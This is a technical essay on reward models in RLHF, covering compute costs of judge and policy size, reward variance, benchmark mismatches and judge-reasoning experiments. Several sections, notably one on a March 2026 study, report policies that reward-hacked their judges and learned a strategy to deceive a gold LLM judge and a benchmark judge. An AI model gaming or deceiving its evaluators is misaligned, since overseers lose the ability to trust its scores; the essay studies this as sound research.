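Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, but Nvidia's reward model normally reads only the answer. If the answer makes up a tenth of the response, scoring it takes a tenth of the compute needed to score the whole response. Training with the 72-billion-parameter judge also worked without a KL penalty, so it needed no reference model, and the policy's share of the compute fell from $10NT$ to $8NT$.

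Under these assumptions, training with the 72-billion judge takes 70.4 billion operations per token, 56 billion for the policy and 14.4 billion for scoring. The 7-billion judge takes only 1.4 billion for scoring, but if it also needs a KL penalty, the policy's share rises to 70 billion and the total to 71.4 billion, about the same as with the large judge. If the final answer made up half of the response, the total would be 128 billion with the large judge and 77 billion with the small judge and KL penalty. A large judge therefore adds the least compute per token when the final answer is short relative to the reasoning.

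### A reasoning judge in a 2026 model

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues describe a pairing that needs more compute. Both models are mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The policy has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The judge, built from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active. The judge is about eight times the policy's size by total parameters and about seven times by active parameters, which determine the number of operations.

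The judge reads two responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score, and ranks them. For every prompt, it compares all pairs of the policy's responses. Nvidia had used the same kind of judge for an earlier model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies the choice by citing evidence that reasoning judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking.

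The computation needed to compare every pair grows quickly with the number of responses. Eight responses form 28 pairs, or 3.5 comparisons per response, and 16 form 120 pairs, or 7.5 per response. Suppose there are eight responses, each final answer is a tenth of its response, and the judge reads only the answers and writes reasoning four times as long as one answer. Each comparison then involves six answer-lengths of text, two for the answers and four for the reasoning. At 44 billion operations per token, the judge uses about 92 billion operations for each token the policy writes. Generating the responses, running the reference pass and updating the policy together take 30 billion operations per token, so the judge would account for three quarters of the computation.

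Even with this judge, the developers still adjusted the rewards for length and added a bonus for concise responses of sufficient quality, which limited the number of tokens the model used.

### Training the judge, memory and speed

The formula counts the compute used to run a reward model but not to train it. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model once through 82,000 pairs, or 164,000 responses. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as scoring, so it used as much compute as scoring 492,000 responses of the same length. The RLHF run lasted about 800 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, so the reward model scored roughly 820,000 responses. Training it therefore took about 60% as much compute as using it for one run. A developer can spread this compute over several policies by reusing the reward model, as Nvidia did with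 its 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models.

A reasoning judge can take far more compute to train. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia trained the judge with reinforcement learning, using 128 prompts per batch and eight written judgments per prompt. For each judgment, Nvidia had to generate the reasoning as well as train on it.

Large judges also need a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter judge takes up 144 gigabytes. A policy in training often needs about 16 bytes per parameter, including the extra memory for the update, so an 8-billion-parameter policy takes up around 128 gigabytes. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* would take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, because all 235 billion parameters have to be available even though each token uses only 22 billion.

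Operation counts are also a poor guide to training time. A reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the policy has to generate them one after another. Generation therefore uses the hardware less efficiently, and scoring usually takes a smaller share of the time than of the operations. A reasoning judge lacks this advantage because it also generates token by token. If training has to wait for its output, the expensive hardware that updates the policy may sit idle.

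### Training cost and serving cost

After training, users normally receive responses from the policy alone, so a larger reward model adds compute only during training, while a larger policy also adds compute to every later response. Serving a policy with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token. If a developer doubles the policy's size, the extra serving compute equals the extra training compute once users have received five times as many tokens as the policy generated in training.

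A developer whose policy and reward model each have 8 billion parameters could enlarge the reward model to 72 billion or the policy to 16 billion. If the reward model reads whole responses, training takes 224 billion operations per token with the larger reward model and 176 billion with the larger policy. But serving each token to users takes 16 billion operations with the 8-billion policy and 32 billion with the 16-billion one. Enlarging the reward model therefore takes less total computation once users have received more than three times as many tokens as the policy generated in training. For a run the size of Nvidia's, that threshold is about 2.5 million responses of the same length as those in training.

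This comparison covers only cost. The larger policy may still write better responses, in which case the developer has to decide whether the improvement is worth paying for in every response. The reward model's cost advantage also depends on leaving it out of the finished product. If the product uses best-of-n, a larger reward model raises the serving cost too.

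## Why a more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

Nvidia's developers found that the judge with the highest static accuracy did not always train the best policy. One possible reason is that accuracy measures only how often a judge scores the better response higher, not how far apart the scores are. Many training algorithms use that distance to set how much they change the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge can rank every response correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly.

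### When the scores barely differ

Their result concerns reward variance, which measures how much a judge's scores differ across the responses that a policy tends to write:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

For a single prompt, the reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy. If a judge scores a tactful note to the neighbour at 0.51 and a rude one at 0.50, it ranks them correctly, but the pair adds almost nothing to the variance.

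A simplified policy, with one adjustable number for each possible response, shows why this slows training. If response $i$ has probability $p_i$ and score $r_i$, and the average score is $\bar r$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that response's number is:

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

No $p_i$ is larger than 1, so the squares of these slopes add up to at most the variance. When the variance is close to zero, every slope is too, and the training objective is nearly flat.

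A flat start would matter little if the slopes then grew quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that they cannot. If $t_\gamma$ is the training time needed to raise the average reward by $\gamma$, then:

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

Here $V$ is the variance at the start of training. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If $C$ stays the same, dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the gold score and the proxy score, and does not include accuracy. Because the bound is only a minimum, high variance does not guarantee fast progress, and the progress may be in the wrong direction.

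For the simplified policy, the researchers also proved that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate judge only has to score one good response far above all the others.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, and their true values are 1, 0.8 and 0. A correctly ordered judge scores them 1, 0.02 and 0. A swapped judge, which wrongly prefers B to A, scores them 0.9, 1 and 0. The average scores are 0.0198 and 0.499, so the variances are:

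$$0.01(1)^2 + 0.49(0.02)^2 - 0.0198^2 \approx 0.01$$

$$0.01(0.9)^2 + 0.49(1)^2 - 0.499^2 \approx 0.25$$

With the correctly ordered judge, B's score is barely above the average, so its slope is only about 0.0001. With the swapped judge, the slope is about 0.245. The table shows the simplified policy's average true value during training, calculated with exact slopes and no KL penalty. Time is in arbitrary units.

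| Training time | Correctly ordered judge | Swapped judge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The swapped judge moves the policy from C to B almost at once. With the correctly ordered judge, the policy improves mainly by learning to write A, which it rarely tries. Even at time 50, it writes A only about 3% of the time. The two runs cross at about time 75. After that, the swapped judge's run falls behind, because the judge's error has led its policy to settle on B, where it cannot do much better than 0.8.

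The swapped judge would be 67% accurate on a fixed test that included each of the three pairs once. But among pairs of different responses drawn from the starting policy, it is right 98% of the time, because A is so rare. By time 50 this on-policy accuracy has fallen to about 84%, even though the judge is unchanged, because C has become rare and A appears in more of the pairs.

The size of the handicap depends on the algorithm. A group of eight responses from the starting policy contains no A 92% of the time. In those groups, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference between B leading C by 0.02 and by 1. GRPO would therefore begin moving the policy from C to B at a similar speed with either judge. But dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies random errors in the scores. Razin and colleagues warn of a similar problem with multiplying all rewards by a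 constant, and doing so did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

In online DPO, the judge only picks the better response, so how much higher that response scores does not matter. The researchers proved that no judge can do better in best-of-n than a perfectly accurate one.

### Testing accuracy against variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold judge. They trained five proxy judges on comparisons that the gold judge had labelled. Comparisons between the policy's own responses made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the five training sets, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses.

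A sixth judge used the gold scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved the ranking of responses to each prompt. On the common scale used for all the judges, a variance of 0.63 means about 63% of the spread in scores was between responses to the same prompt and the rest was between prompts.

| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
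|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% policy responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% policy responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers trained the policy with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The compressed judge raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate judges did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold judge. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner when training on a proxy, and sometimes fell.

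After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with a judge's variance and −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. This is strong evidence against choosing a judge by static accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that variance caused the gains. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, so either could explain why some proxies produced larger gains. The compressed judge separates the two, but only because it gives almost no signal on half of the prompts, which is an unusual defect.

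Variance also predicted the gain in gold score less reliably in three further experiments with 1-billion-parameter policies, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.89. Each correlation is based on only a handful of judges.

More accurate judges also tended to reach a given gold score at a smaller KL distance. A high-variance judge can therefore look better than an accurate one when policies are compared after equal training time, but worse when they are compared at equal KL distance.

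### The best judge depends on the policy

The variance depends on the policy as well as the judge. Suppose there are two excellent ways to write to the neighbour, one offering to walk the dog and the other suggesting a chat over coffee. One judge gives a high score only to the dog-walking offer, and another only to the coffee invitation. A policy that sometimes offers to walk the dog will learn quickly from the first judge and hardly at all from the second, while the reverse is true of a policy that sometimes suggests coffee. Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the two policies start with the same average quality.

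They then trained several policies against four public reward models. The table compares two 1-billion-parameter policies from the Llama 3.2 family. The researchers fine-tuned one on example responses, and the other was Meta's instruction-tuned version.

| Judge | RewardBench score | Gold gain, fine-tuned policy | Gold gain, instruction-tuned policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
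| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The largest judge, with 8 billion parameters, was the best for one policy and the worst for the other. The two policies are the same size, so policy size cannot explain the reversal. The judges also differed in training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of judge size.

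Some of these differences are small. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter judge lost its lead with the fine-tuned policy, and the four gains were too close to rank. With a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned policy, the gains were also nearly equal, ranging from 0.091 to 0.099.

Neither variance nor accuracy fully predicted which judge did best. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy score. But it was also the least accurate, and little of that rise carried over to the gold score. With the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter policy, GRM-Gemma-2-2B did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter judge, despite having lower variance and lower accuracy.

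The measurements suggest another reason why larger policies might gain less from the same judge, as they did in Hou and colleagues' experiments. When the fine-tuned Llama policy grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, the variance fell by 14% to 21%, depending on the judge. A larger policy may write responses that are more alike in quality, which leaves smaller differences for the judge to score. But in the Pythia family, the variance hardly changed between 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

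### Earlier evidence from 2024

Researchers reported a mismatch between judges' accuracy and training results before there was a theory to explain it. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained policies from three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to answer factual questions. They stopped training their judges at different points to get a range of accuracies, such as 49% to 69% for judging relevance. The best policies came from judges of moderate accuracy.

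Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting under very accurate judges. For relevance, the judge that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate judge, which resembles the pattern in the later theory. For factuality, however, the judge that trained the best policy gave less variable rewards. Their figures also show how rewards varied during training, not how they varied among responses to one prompt.

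Chance may be a simpler explanation for the paradox. The study compared the most accurate judge with many less accurate ones, so one of the others could easily come first by luck. The judges that graded the final policies were also hardly more accurate than the best ones used in training, and the relevance grader, for example, was only 69.6% accurate. The study did not vary the size of the judge, so it is not evidence that a larger judge is a worse teacher.

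Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and results more systematically. They trained ten judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Each judge in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold judges. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

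$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}} - J_0}{J_{\text{gold}} - J_0}$$

$J_0$ is the starting policy's gold score. $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the gold score after optimizing against the proxy, and $J_{\text{gold}}$ is the gold score after optimizing against the gold judge. If these are 0, 0.6 and 1, optimizing against the proxy achieves 60% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, so more accurate judges were usually better. But judges with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and only some led to overoptimization.

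The most informative test pairs also depended on the method. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and PPO results when it compared very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the judge's accuracy on high-quality responses matters more for PPO because PPO moves the policy further. By the same reasoning, a test built from a weak policy's responses may poorly predict how a judge will perform with a stronger policy.

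*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the leading judges of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to train worse policies. The paper introduced a larger benchmark, with 18,593 prompts to RewardBench's 2,985, and checked it against the results of RLHF training.

### Judges built on the policy's own lineage

*RewardBench 2* shows how misleading a benchmark can be even when it predicts best-of-n performance well. Across 113 judges, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-n performance was 0.87. The researchers then used 17 judges to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table omits three judges with very low benchmark scores.

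| Judges | Benchmark score | Best-of-n score | Score after PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Built on Tulu, similar prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The judges built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy in training. Among the nine well-matched judges, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO. Accuracy still mattered at the bottom of the range, where a judge that scored 6.1 on the benchmark lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

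Llama Instruct and Tulu share the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, so a shared pretrained model does not guarantee that a judge will suit a policy. The researchers also found that judges slightly favour responses from the model they were initialised from, but did not establish that this bias caused the poor PPO results. Low reward variance, which they did not measure, could also be a cause.

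The well-matched judges may also have had nearly equal results in part because the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run. A judge whose policy soon began to decline could therefore look as good as one whose policy kept its gains. All 17 judges had about 8 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show whether a larger judge would have raised the ceiling.

### What a stronger judge has to mean

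The same judges can rank differently by size, accuracy and usefulness in training. The 70-billion-parameter judge released with *RewardBench 2* scored 76.1 on the benchmark and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart scored 72.8, but an 8-billion-parameter judge from another developer, Skywork, scored 84.1. In the creative-writing experiments of 2026, higher static accuracy went with worse training results.

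A judge's strength as a teacher, meaning the rise in gold score when a policy trains against it, therefore depends on the policy, the algorithm and the length of training. In the example with three responses, the swapped judge is the stronger teacher until about time 75 and the weaker one afterwards. Enlarging the policy can also change a judge's strength, because the larger policy produces different responses for the judge to tell apart.

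If a "stronger" judge meant only one that trains a better policy, the claim that stronger judges train better policies would be true by definition. For a useful comparison with policy size, strength has to be defined by something developers can choose before training, such as the judge's parameter count, with its training data held fixed. Developers can then measure the judge's accuracy and variance on each policy's own responses to help explain why a larger judge did or did not help.

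## Small judges that reason against larger judges that do not

Developers can strengthen a judge by giving it more parameters or by having it reason before each score. In March 2026, researchers compared the two approaches in training. Policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge finished with high gold scores, while the gold scores of policies trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning rose and then fell sharply. But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge.

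### Computation at scoring time

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a judge that improves when it uses more computation per score. The judge writes the principles it will apply to a prompt and then a critique based on them (*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, 2025). It does this several times in parallel, and the system combines the results by voting or uses another model to discard poor critiques.

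If each verdict had an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. As with ensembles, shared mistakes usually make the real gain smaller. Raychev and colleagues saw only modest gains from voting over 5 or 16 verdicts.

A judge can also have more parameters and do more reasoning. *RM-R1* (2025) reports training models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to reason about responses before judging them. The larger models scored higher on three reward-model benchmarks and also gained more from the training. Both results come from fixed sets of responses, not from training a policy.

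A small reasoning judge doesn't necessarily use less computation than a large answer-only judge. In the March 2026 experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per score. Suppose that a 4-billion-parameter judge writes the same amount and reads $L$ tokens of instructions, prompt and response. At two operations per parameter per token, it uses as many operations as a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge when:

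$$4\,(L + 982) = 14\,L$$

The two are equal at about 390 tokens. For longer inputs, the small reasoning judge uses fewer operations, though it may still be slower.

### The setup

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 117 billion parameters. It scored each response from 0 to 9, and the researchers used its judgments to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. The answer-only judges had 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and learned to predict the gold score directly.

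The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning on about 164,000 examples (distillation), then trained them further with GRPO, rewarding verdicts that matched the gold judge's.

The researchers measured static agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

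Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the two judges and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge from 41.7 to 87.8, so its remaining disagreement was about 12% of the chance level. The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. A developer who relied on static agreement would therefore have chosen the larger answer-only judge.

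The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The researchers trained them with GRPO, in some cases for well over 1,000 steps, and scored the results with both the training judge and the gold judge.

### Larger answer-only judges delayed the decline

Most policies trained by answer-only judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold scores rose at first and then fell. This happened with all three policies and with every size of answer-only judge.

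Judge size still mattered. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and raised the peak in the gold score. Gao and colleagues had found the same with much older models.

The researchers plotted gold scores against training steps rather than KL distance, so some of the delay could be due to the larger judges moving their policies more slowly. Slower movement would not explain the higher peaks, because a policy that follows the same curve more slowly still reaches the same maximum, only later.

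A KL penalty didn't prevent the decline either. The researchers trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy exploited the judge at every setting. Coste and colleagues had prevented overoptimization of a single reward model with a coefficient of 0.2, but they used PPO and different rewards, so the coefficients are not directly comparable.

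### Reasoning judges appeared to prevent it

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum score from their training judges. Unlike the policies trained with answer-only judges, they finished with high gold scores too. Their gold scores improved slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose quickly, so stopping at step 600 would have missed most of the improvement.

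The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, was less successful. The gold score rose more slowly at first than with the answer-only judge of the same size, but reached a higher peak. It then fell as training continued, though less severely. Size therefore still mattered for reasoning judges, at least between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

Using an ordinary reasoning model as the judge was not enough either. When the researchers trained policies against Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, without fine-tuning it first, the scores it gave rose quickly but the gold scores improved only a little.

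### Which part of the judge's training mattered

The judges in the main comparison differed in what they learned from as well as in whether they reasoned. For each training example, an answer-only judge learned from a score, while a reasoning judge also learned from the gold judge's reasoning behind that score. If that reasoning averaged about 1,000 tokens, the reasoning judges saw roughly 160 million tokens of it. The researchers ran further experiments to test which differences mattered.

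| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---:|---|
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B answer-only with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8B reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High at the end |
| 4B reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Never reached a high level |
| 8B reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Never reached a high level |
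| 8B reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Lower on average than with high effort |
| 8B reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than with medium effort |

The researchers trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without first distilling the gold judge's reasoning into them. Policies trained by these judges exploited them much as other policies had exploited the answer-only judges. At 4 billion parameters, omitting distillation lowered static agreement by less than a point but completely changed the training result. The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential.

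This may help explain why reasoning judges have done worse in other experiments. In creative writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges without the gold judge's reasoning, and answer-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings.

The gold judge wrote a list of criteria, called a rubric, for each prompt. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge used these rubrics both when it learned to judge and when it trained the policies. The rubrics raised the original model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but the fine-tuned model's only from 87.8 to 89.7. The 89.7 was slightly higher than the best reasoning judge's agreement, yet policies still exploited the answer-only judge, so knowing the gold judge's criteria was not a substitute for learning from its reasoning.

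The gold model can reason at low, medium or high effort. The researchers distilled its reasoning at each level into an 8-billion-parameter judge, which then wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens per score. Static agreement rose by 6.1 points from low to medium effort and by 3.4 points from medium to high, though each step up took almost five times as many tokens.

Policies reached high training scores faster with the low-effort judge than with the medium-effort one, but exploited it more severely. The medium-effort judge produced better policies by the gold standard, especially from Qwen2.5, and the high-effort judge did better still on average. The low-effort judge had only about 125,000 training examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others, which may partly explain its weakness.

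**Comparing pairs.** The researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to choose the better of two responses. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the answer-only version from 79.8% to 90.0% and that of the reasoning version from 85.0% to 94.8%. During policy training, each response in a GRPO group received a reward equal to the share of the other responses it beat:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,\big]$$

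$G$ is the number of responses in the group, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the judge prefers $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. These rewards measure only how responses compare within a group, so their average does not rise as the policy improves. The researchers therefore measured progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. Training with the reasoning judge again produced a policy with a high gold score, while the policy trained with the answer-only judge severely exploited that judge.

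### The high scores came from deception

The researchers inspected roughly 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned a general strategy for getting high scores from the gold judge without doing the requested task well. It used this strategy consistently in these responses, so its high gold scores were not evidence of quality.

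The policies may have learned to deceive the judge when their gold scores jumped late in training. A policy learns an exploit slowly while it rarely uses it, which would explain a long period of slow improvement followed by a rapid rise. The researchers suggest that the policies had discovered effective strategies after enough exploration. But the example they published came from step 1,100, after the jump, so the slower gains before it may have included real improvement.

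The researchers had already written rules into the gold judge's instructions to guard against manipulative responses they had seen in preliminary experiments, and OpenAI had trained the model with this kind of manipulation in mind. After finding the new strategy, the researchers changed the format, content and structure of the instructions and added rules aimed directly at the strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

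The strategy also worked on another judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which compared each of the Llama policies' responses with one from a baseline model on the widely used Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The scores below are adjusted for length and formatting using style control, which Nvidia's developers also used.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained by 8B pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
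| Llama 8B, trained by 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 38.2% |

In creative writing, both 8-billion-parameter policies appeared about as good as some of the strongest models compared. On hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics problems, the policy trained with individual scores did much worse, but the one trained on pairs nearly matched o3. Without style control, the policy trained on pairs scored 99.2% in creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered these scores but left them very high. It cannot remove an advantage that comes from anything else.

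The benchmark used different prompts and a different judge from those used in training, and it compared responses in pairs, while the 4-billion-parameter judge had scored them one at a time. A policy can therefore learn to deceive one language-model judge and then deceive another that was not used in its training.

It is less clear how widely the strategy works. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models and may share weaknesses that another developer's judge would not have. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over the benchmark's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, because GPT-4.1's versions are more clearly identified. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies also did not reach similar benchmark scores, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

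### How a gold judge can miss overoptimization

The policy learned to deceive the gold judge without ever training on its scores. It trained only against the smaller judge, so the strategy must have worked on both. A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose the proxy score $P$ and gold score $G$ of a response are:

$$P = Q + S + U \qquad\qquad G = Q + S$$

$Q$ is the response's real quality, $S$ is an error that both judges make, and $U$ is an error that only the proxy makes. The table gives invented values for three responses.

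| Response | $Q$ | $S$ | $U$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest attempt | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits an error only the proxy makes | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Exploits an error both judges make | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Training rewards the two exploits equally, although both are much worse than the honest attempt. Only the exploit that depends on the proxy's own error can be detected from the gold score. The exploit that works on both judges looks like a large improvement by that score.

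Distillation may have made the second kind more likely, because a judge that learns to imitate the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its mistakes. Policies trained with reasoning judges that had not been distilled still found ways to earn high scores, but those methods didn't deceive the gold judge.

The researchers offer a more favourable interpretation, that detailed reasoning gives a judge better supervision than verdicts alone. Both interpretations could be true. A judge that imitates the gold judge more closely has fewer errors of its own, so a policy can raise its score only by improving or by exploiting errors the two judges share. If an 8-billion-parameter policy has little room to improve, exploiting the shared errors may raise its score more.

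If the proxy were an exact copy of the gold judge, their scores would be identical and $U$ would always be zero. The experiment could then never detect overoptimization, however bad the responses became. Making the proxy more like the gold judge therefore improves the measured result partly by making some failures undetectable.

A fall in the gold score is still useful evidence, because when a policy's training judge scores it near the maximum and the gold judge scores it low, at least one of them is badly wrong. The answer-only results are therefore good evidence that larger judges delay some kinds of exploitation. A rise in the gold score is weaker evidence because it could come from better responses or from errors that both judges make. The experiment does not establish that the small reasoning judges trained better policies than the large answer-only ones.

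The method also applies less well to ordinary RLHF, where developers can collect people's preferences but usually don't have a detailed record of the reasoning behind each one. The part of the judge's training that mattered most in this experiment is therefore hard to reproduce with human labels. People might also notice when a response fails to do the task, which the language-model judges did not.

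### What it means for judge and policy size

A judge with many more parameters than the policy can still be exploited. An 8-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit a weakness in gpt-oss-120b, which has almost 15 times as many parameters. The gap in active parameters is much smaller, because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 5 billion active. But the policy succeeded even though the judge reasoned before scoring, and the researchers could not fix the problem by changing the judge's instructions.

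The Llama policy could manipulate its judges even though it had only 8 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had warned that such manipulation might break their scaling laws. Their formula does not describe a run in which the gold score keeps rising because the policy has learned to deceive the gold judge.

The experiment cannot show whether a larger policy is more likely to learn such a strategy. Its three policies ranged only from 4 to 8 billion parameters and came from different model families. The largest was the one that did so well on Arena-Hard-V2, but its family or earlier training could explain that as easily as its size.

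Testing a judge for weaknesses before training could reduce the risk. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published ways of exploiting a judge a policy will learn when it trains against one, so that developers can screen judges in advance. But a test for known weaknesses can miss new ones. In the March 2026 experiment, the judges' instructions guarded against the manipulation seen in preliminary runs, but the policy still found a strategy that worked.

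## Both sizes varied in creative writing

In a study published in October 2026, Raychev and colleagues enlarged the policy and the judge in turn, using models from one family, and rated the policies' short stories on a common scale. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size raised the rating almost four times as much as doubling the judge's. With reasoning judges, doubling the judge's size raised it about twice as much as doubling the policy's.

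### A gold judge trained on Reddit votes

The preference data came from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) had used the votes to pair stories written for the same prompt. They kept a pair only if each story had at least 10 votes and the favourite had a clear lead. The favourite also had to be the newer story, because an older one has had more time to collect votes. They balanced the lengths so that a judge could not succeed by always choosing the longer story.

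Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 21,000 of these pairs. The model read two stories and picked the better one without writing any reasoning. On 1,000 pairs outside its training data, its choice matched the votes 79% of the time. The researchers used this model as their gold judge, first to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories for training the smaller judges and later to rate the policies.

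The 79% applies to stories that people wrote. Fein and colleagues tested a similar judge, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that agreed with the votes on 78% of pairs, by having it rank 64 model-written stories for each of 40 prompts. They then showed 46 people the top and bottom stories. The participants chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom story 41%, a small difference for stories ranked best and worst of 64. Raychev and colleagues used a larger gold judge, but it was trained on the same kind of votes, so a higher gold rating may not mean that readers would like the stories much more.

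### How the judges and policies learned

The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size had an answer-only version, trained to reproduce the gold judge's verdicts, and a reasoning version, trained with GRPO. The reasoning version generated eight analyses of each pair, and an analysis was rewarded if its final verdict matched the gold judge's, whether or not the analysis made sense.

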